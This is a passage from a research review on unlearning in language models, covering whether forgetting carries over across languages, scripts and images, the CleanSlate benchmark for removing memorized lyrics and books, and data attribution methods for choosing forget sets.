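Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into four more languages. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the facts in one language, used DPO to unlearn two authors in one language, and measured the share of answers that matched the truth in meaning. The table shows the change in that share, in percentage points, when they asked in the language the model had learned the facts in.

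| Learned in (score before) | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93) | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese (82) | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German (90) | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian (95) | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish (99) | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning facts in the language they were learned in removed nearly all of them. Unlearning with a translated forget set usually removed much less, and facts learned in Chinese survived unlearning in every other language. Forgetting carried over most among the three languages that use the Latin alphabet, and unlearning in English had the largest effect on the other two. The result for facts learned in Turkish is odd, because the model could answer only 11% of the questions about them in English, yet unlearning them in English lowered its Turkish accuracy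 by 55 points.

Xiang and colleagues think the model retrieves a fact through a representation shared across languages, but often fails to express it in the language of the question. When they asked the English-trained model questions in German but told it to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points. A low score in another language is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, since the model may still store the answer but be unable to express it in that language.

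Unlearning seems to act mainly on the later layers, where the model prepares its output. Xiang and colleagues used questions about other authors to calculate the average change that unlearning makes to the hidden states. They then subtracted this change from the unlearned model's hidden states as it answered, which restored about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. They chose the strength of the correction by testing it on the forgotten facts, so these figures are the most an attacker could recover this way.

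*Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal et al., 2026) avoided the problem of expression by fine-tuning Aya-Expanse-8B on TOFU in all ten languages tested. Forgetting still stayed mostly in the language of the forget set. After unlearning in English, the model invented an award when asked in English what prize Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won, but it still gave the correct answer, the Prix Goncourt, when asked in French. There were large exceptions. With a KL penalty added to gradient difference, unlearning in Russian reduced the English answers to 20% of their original probability, while unlearning in English reduced the Russian answers to 38%. Languages with similar grammar tended to share more forgetting, but the correlation was modest (0.35 to 0.40).

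Forgetting can fail to carry over to the same language written in a different alphabet. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested UNLEARN, which finds and removes the directions in the model's weights that encode the target facts. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 had a forget quality of 0.257 in English, 0.197 in Spanish and 0.174 in Hindi written in Latin letters, all above the paper's threshold of 0.1. In Hindi script, it scored 0.040 and failed. Poor translation is an unlikely cause, because Lizzo and Heck report in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) that bilingual reviewers accepted 96.5% of the translations in Hindi script and 94.25% of the romanized ones.

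General damage is a more likely explanation, because a damaged model can score poorly on forget quality without having kept the facts. Utility in Hindi script fell from 0.410 to 0.284. Lizzo and Heck also conclude that most other methods fail to carry over between languages, but on Llama 3 those methods had already missed the threshold in English, so there was no successful forgetting to carry over.

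### Text and images

Many current models accept pictures as well as text, so a user can ask about a person without knowing their name. Liu and colleagues wrote each forget passage in two versions. One names the entity, as in "Taylor Swift was born in West Reading, Pennsylvania", and the other pairs a photograph with "The person in the picture was born in West Reading, Pennsylvania". They tested with different photographs, so the model could not rely on having seen the image before.

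After text-only unlearning with NPO, accuracy on text questions fell by 41% of its original value, but accuracy on the same questions with a photograph fell by 14%. Unlearning with photographs carried over better to text. It reduced accuracy by 45% on photograph questions and 26% on text questions. The other methods showed the same imbalance. After text-only gradient ascent, one model responded that it was not sure where Taylor Swift was born, but answered "Reading, Pennsylvania" when given a picture of her.

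Unsuppressed answer tokens can't explain this result, because both versions of the passage contain the same answer. Text-only unlearning seems to weaken the link between the name and the fact but leave much of the link between the face and the fact intact. If so, a former pupil could get the schoolteacher's biography by uploading a staff photograph, provided the model could recognize her.

The best format for unlearning may depend on how the model learned the fact. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models forgot a fact about equally in text and images when unlearning used the format in which they had learned it, and unevenly otherwise. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' results, since a model presumably learns most birthplaces from text. However, the model in Liu and colleagues' experiment had learned about the entities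 from an unknown mixture of captions, articles and pictures.

### When forgetting did carry over

The clearest successes involved several forms of the same knowledge. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on facts in one wording or several, and found that facts with several wordings were easier to unlearn across different datasets and models. Lizzo and Heck found that unlearning facts in all but one of a model's languages consistently produced better forgetting in the remaining language than unlearning them in a single language did. They also isolated the weight directions that all the languages shared. Removing these made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing the directions specific to one language affected almost only that language.

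A simple calculation shows why variety might help. Suppose the gradient for each form of a fact is the sum of a part $s$ that all forms share and a part $e_i$ specific to that form, with all these parts orthogonal and every $e_i$ the same length $|e|$. After one small step of gradient ascent on $n$ forms, the effect on a form outside the forget set, as a fraction of the effect on those inside it, is

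$$\frac{|s|^2}{|s|^2 + |e|^2/n}$$

If $|s|^2 = 1$ and $|e|^2 = 4$, training on one form carries over at 20% strength and training on four carries over at 50%, because averaging partly cancels the specific parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. With four forms, however, each step causes less forgetting on the forms in the forget set, so the engineer needs more steps to reach the same result there. Learning a fact in several wordings before unlearning might help by making $s$ larger.

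*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearning on TOFU mainly suppresses the pattern of the questions rather than the key words in them. It proposes having GPT-4o rewrite the forget set in varied sentence structures, much as BiForget adds paraphrases. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), however, found broadly similar forgetting with and without paraphrases in training. Testing with paraphrases did show that earlier work had overestimated how much models forgot.

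Unlearning was less effective when each fact was reduced to its bare content. In *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, Xiong, Pepe and Chang tested unlearning of the Harry Potter novels with either the original text or triplets like those in CONFS. The original text reduced scores for remembering the books by 79% to 84%, and the triplets by only 22% to 56%. But the triplets did much less damage to other knowledge, with losses of 13% to 20%, compared with 40% to 55% for the original text. Part of the difference may reflect weaker training, because the triplets contain far fewer words, although Xiong and colleagues doubled the number of passes to compensate.

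Forgetting carried over between languages much better for stereotypes than for facts. Farashah and colleagues trained a model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions such as which nationality a wealthy person has, and it then gave fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages. But the model may have learned to choose "Unknown" in general, because without a penalty to prevent this, it also gave neutral answers to unrelated questions. Such a tendency can spread across languages without the model losing any particular association.

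The order of a model's training stages can also affect whether it forgets paraphrases. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) compared six models that had gone through the same stages in different orders. The same unlearning method made all six forget the original wording, but only two also forgot paraphrases. The schoolteacher's company therefore can't assume that a method that made one model forget paraphrases will do the same for the next version of its chatbot, even if it trains both on the same data.

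## Whether having the exact target text solves the problem

Most of the failures described so far involve a forget set that differs from what the model has stored. If a songwriter wants a model to stop reciting a song, a company can avoid much of that difference by copying the standard lyrics into the forget set. Jha and colleagues used their CleanSlate benchmark to test whether using a standard text is enough, and compared this approach with searching a training corpus for the text.

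### The task

For each of six models, the researchers drew 50 works from the songs and books that the model could partly recite (38 for Olmo-3-7B, which could recite fewer). A curator receives the text of these works and a corpus to search, and returns a forget set. An unlearning method then updates the model. Afterward, the model should no longer recite the requested works, but should recite every other work in the benchmark as well as it did before. It should also answer questions about the content of all the works and keep its scores on six general tests of skills such as mathematics and programming.

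The researchers measure recitation by counting extractable stretches, those whose second half the model would reproduce exactly with a probability $p$ of at least 0.001. For an opening $x$ and a continuation $z$ of 100 characters each, $p$ is the product of the token probabilities:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{|z|} \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

The threshold comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to continuations of 50 tokens. At that length, the tokens need an average probability of $0.001^{1/50}$, or about 0.87. A hundred characters of English make only about 25 tokens, so in CleanSlate an average of $0.001^{1/25}$, or 0.76, is enough.

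The cutoff affects how to read the results. If each of the 25 tokens in a stretch has a probability of 0.80, then $p = 0.8^{25} \approx 0.004$ and the stretch counts as extractable. If each probability falls to 0.75, $p$ is about 0.0008 and the stretch no longer counts. A slight drop in token probabilities can therefore look like complete suppression of a weakly memorized passage, while a passage whose probability falls from 90% to 1% still counts as extractable.

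### Searching for the text or copying it

Three of the curators search text prepared for training the Olmo 3 models. Two search different parts of it using BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, and the third looks for the longest exact matches. All three turn their results into at most 128 forget examples per work. A fourth curator copies every test passage directly from the requested works. Jha and colleagues treat it as a stress test because it assumes access to the test, but a company that had the lyrics could do nearly the same.

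The table shows the results with SimNPO. Each pair of figures gives the percentage drop in the number of extractable stretches, first in the requested works and then in the others. The last column gives the average change, in percentage points, on the six general tests after unlearning with the exact text.

| Model | BM25 search (requested / other) | Exact text (requested / other) | General ability, exact text |
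|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.3 / 38.4 | 96.2 / 85.4 | −7.4 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 43.1 / 30.8 | 100.0 / 97.0 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9 / 51.2 | 100.0 / 100.0 | −10.4 |
| Nemotron-9B | 14.6 / 14.9 | 100.0 / 80.3 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 / 2.1 | 100.0 / 82.7 | −3.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1.0 / 2.9 | 100.0 / 72.2 | −0.9 |
| Average | 21.4 / 23.4 | 99.4 / 86.3 | −5.5 |

The other two searches gave similar averages, with reductions of 20.5% and 21.6% in the requested works and about 26% in the others. Search-based forget sets therefore suppressed the other works at least as much as the requested ones. Olmo-3-32B is a partial exception. All three searches reduced its recitation of the requested works by a larger percentage, and its general ability rose slightly. But it could recite far more of the other works to begin with, so with the search in the table it lost about 2,400 stretches from the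 requested works and 5,300 from the others.

Unlearning with the exact text removed almost everything the songwriter would want removed, but also most of what the model should have kept. Llama-3.1-8B lost all 599 of its requested stretches and practically all of the 11,130 others. Its score on a test of difficult reasoning fell by 37.6 points. Qwen3-8B also lost factual knowledge of the works, answering 34.7% of the questions about their content before unlearning and 12.8% afterward.

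### The same data with different methods

Jha and colleagues then ran UNDIAL and RMU on the same forget sets. The next table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives the reduction in the requested works, the reduction in the others and the change in general ability.

| Forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining text | 10.5 / 18.7 / −0.2 | 98.2 / 83.5 / −1.3 | 32.8 / 35.5 / −12.7 |
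| BM25, late-stage text | 6.8 / 20.1 / −0.6 | 92.9 / 86.5 / −5.3 | 37.4 / 48.2 / −20.5 |
| Exact matches, late-stage text | 7.9 / 20.6 / −0.4 | 84.5 / 79.0 / −2.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 / −17.6 |
| Exact text | 100.0 / 84.9 / −5.1 | 100.0 / 84.1 / +0.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 / −5.9 |

How much the exact text helps depends on the unlearning method. Using it instead of the forget set in the first row increased forgetting by 89.5 points with SimNPO but by only 1.8 with UNDIAL. A developer who tried only SimNPO would conclude that searching the corpus doesn't work, and one who tried only UNDIAL, that it works nearly as well as having the lyrics.

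The RMU averages combine very different results. With the forget set in the first row, RMU removed 97% of the requested stretches from Llama-3.1-8B but ruined the model, reducing its general ability by 38.5 points. The same procedure removed almost nothing from the other two models.

None of the twelve combinations was selective. Jha and colleagues conclude that developers must design the forget set and the unlearning method together. They say a search captures too little of the training data that supports a song. The full set of test stretches captures too much, they say, because the passages a model can recite from one song may be correlated with those from others.

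### Data, settings or missing retain examples

The experiments show that the effect of the data depends on the method, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the content of the forget sets. The sets varied in size, and each method made a fixed number of passes over its set. For Olmo-3-32B, the exact text produced 67,323 examples and the search in the first table produced 2,737, so the model received about 25 times as many updates with the exact text.

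The number of examples can't explain all of the difference in forgetting, however. For Llama-3.1-8B, the exact text produced only a third more examples than the larger BM25 set (8,513 versus 6,350), yet forgetting under SimNPO rose from 16.7% to 100%. The larger BM25 sets also had about twice as many examples as the smaller ones but didn't cause more forgetting on average. A proper control would make the sets equal in size, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* did.

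The comparison between methods is also weak, because Jha and colleagues tested one setting per method. They ran SimNPO for one pass with the forget loss weighted at 0.125, and UNDIAL for two passes with a weight of 1. These weights apply to different losses and are not directly comparable, but a stronger SimNPO run might have made the model forget much more with the search-based sets. The results therefore don't show whether UNDIAL offers a better trade-off than SimNPO or just a more forceful update. With the exact text, both methods removed every requested stretch and suppressed other works by nearly the same amount.

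The losses in general ability look unstable too. SimNPO with the exact text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's general ability by 10.4 points when the request covered 50 works, but by only 1.5 points when the researchers doubled it to 100. They report that the gap in general ability between methods persists at the larger size, but the gap between SimNPO and UNDIAL almost disappeared on Llama-3.1-8B and reversed on Qwen3-8B. The suppression of other works persisted, at 73% to 99% for these two methods.

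That suppression may owe a lot to the retain set, which contained 1,646 passages from Wikipedia and no songs or novels. Nothing in training taught the models to distinguish a requested lyric from any other, so they may have become less confident when continuing verse in general. The results by type of work fit this explanation. With the exact text, SimNPO suppressed 99.5% of the extractable stretches in other songs and 66.9% in other books. Jha and colleagues attribute the gap to the choruses and stock phrases that songs share. But a typical request contained only one or two books, so the forget sets were mostly lyrics, and one would expect more damage to lyrics even if songs shared no phrases.

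*Hubble* (2025) offers some evidence that better retain data would not be enough. Its researchers trained language models from scratch on ordinary text with known passages inserted, including excerpts from obscure books and invented biographies. They then tried to make an 8-billion-parameter model unlearn half of a set of passages it had seen 256 times and keep the other half. RMU, representation rerouting and the newer method SatImp all damaged the model's memory of the half it should have kept. The general pattern was the same when the researchers used that half as the retain set instead of Wikipedia text. They didn't test SimNPO or UNDIAL, which might benefit more from such a retain set.

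Having the exact text doesn't guarantee forgetting either. MUSE supplies the same Harry Potter text that its models learned from, but *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports that NPO with a KL penalty left a verbatim memory score of 54.4. The gradient ascent variants destroyed the models' utility. Wang and colleagues had used NPO to bring verbatim memory of the novels nearly to zero, another sign that results depend heavily on the settings.

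There is also a theoretical limit on methods that receive only the trained model and the exact examples to delete. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that two datasets can produce the same model yet require different models once the same examples are deleted. Suppose, as a toy case, that a "model" stores only the largest number in its training data. The datasets {5, 9} and {7, 9} both produce 9. After the 9 is deleted, retraining would produce 5 from the first dataset and 7 from the second, and nobody can tell from the stored 9 which is right. Matching a retrained reference can therefore require information that ordinary training discards. CleanSlate has the more modest goal of stopping the model from reciting certain works.

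### Tracing an output to its training data

Jha and colleagues suggest that future curators could estimate which training examples caused an output, instead of looking for shared words. This is the aim of data attribution, and influence functions are one way to do it. They estimate what would happen to the loss on an unwanted output $q$ if the model had trained without a document $z$:

$$\Delta L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

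Here $n$ is the number of training documents and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A large positive value means the model would be less likely to produce $q$ if it had not been trained on $z$. Apart from $H$, this is the same dot product of gradients that predicts how a step of gradient ascent on one example affects another. For a large model, $H$ has too many entries to compute, so methods such as EK-FAC approximate it.

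Datamodels estimate the effect by experiment. As Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) explain in *STRIDE*, researchers measure how a model's response changes when it trains without various subsets $A$ of the data, and then fit one number $w_z$ to each document so that

$$\Delta L_A(q) \approx \sum_{z \in A} w_z$$

where $\Delta L_A(q)$ is the change in loss from leaving out $A$. Adding up single effects is risky when documents repeat one another. If two web pages contain the same lyrics, removing either page may change little because the model can learn the song from the other, while removing both may change a lot. Songs whose text appears in a hundred documents are therefore a hard case for attribution.

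Measured accuracy varies widely between methods. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model, and retrained it 400 times on different data. They then calculated the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the actual changes, where 1 is perfect. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, scored 0.983. SOURCE, which uses a few checkpoints saved during training, scored 0.387. EK-FAC and TrackStar, which need only the finished model, scored 0.257 and 0.184. Someone who has only downloaded a model therefore cannot use MAGIC, except on data they add by fine-tuning.

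Even checking the accuracy of attribution takes a lot of computation. The tests in *LoRIF* (2026) required training five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each of 100 subsets, or 500 models in all, which would be infeasible with a leading commercial model. STRIDE reduces the computation needed for attribution by training small add-ons that imitate the effect of training on a subset. Dagli and colleagues report that it achieves the best accuracy on pretraining data for models of up to 1.38 billion parameters and runs more than 12 times as fast as the strongest alternatives. However, it assumes that only a small fraction of the training examples matters for each output.

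Computing power is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model at 5.6 sequences of 512 tokens per second, using four high-end processors. A trillion tokens, or about 1.95 billion such sequences, would take eleven years at that speed. With 4,000 processors and perfect scaling, it would take about four days. A large developer could pay for that, especially if it processed many requests together, but the method's estimates correlated only weakly with the truth on GPT-2.

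Removing the documents with the highest scores may also accomplish little. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a small model's toxic output. Leaving out the 10% of documents with the most influence reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Leaving out half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. Suppressing selected tokens during training instead cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Quirke and colleagues also had success with tokens. They fine-tuned a model on biology papers, then repeated the training without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential. This raised the loss on hazardous questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens.

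### Attribution as a curator

*Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents RASLIK, a method that uses attribution to choose forget data. RASLIK compares the gradient of an unwanted output with a compressed version of each training example's gradient. It puts examples with similar gradients in the forget set and those with opposing gradients in the retain set.

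Its developers fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions mixed with planted material, such as 2,000 question-answer pairs about a virtual world, and had each curator select sets of the same size. After unlearning on Pythia-2.8B with gradient difference, the ROUGE-L score on the planted material was 0.419 with BM25's selections and 0.098 with RASLIK's, close to the 0.080 for a curator given the list of planted examples. Scores on retained material were all similar. When RASLIK's forget set was paired with a random retain set, the score on the planted material rose to 0.153, so the choice of retain data also mattered.

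RASLIK's advantage over random selection again depended on the model and method. On Pythia, with a KL penalty in place of the ordinary retain loss, random selection produced more forgetting than RASLIK (0.131 versus 0.160), though it preserved slightly less. On OLMo-2-7B with gradient difference, the two gave almost the same results. All these tests used material planted in a fine-tuning set of 22,000 to 57,000 examples, which is far easier to search than a pretraining corpus.

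Influence estimates could also help shorten a forget set. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) first dropped the examples that had almost no influence on the model, then unlearned the rest, which cut computation by up to about half. This might suit requests to unlearn songs, since most passages of a typical song cannot be extracted from the model anyway.

Facts are harder to trace than lyrics. Matlin and colleagues point to research in which the most influential training examples often supported a model's answer without stating the fact. If a chatbot says that the schoolteacher worked in Leeds, the documents ranked most influential might be about other chemistry teachers or other schools in the city, and unlearning them could damage what the model knows about those people and places. The company would also need an output to trace, so it could look for where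 the model learned about the car accident only after somebody had got the model to mention it.
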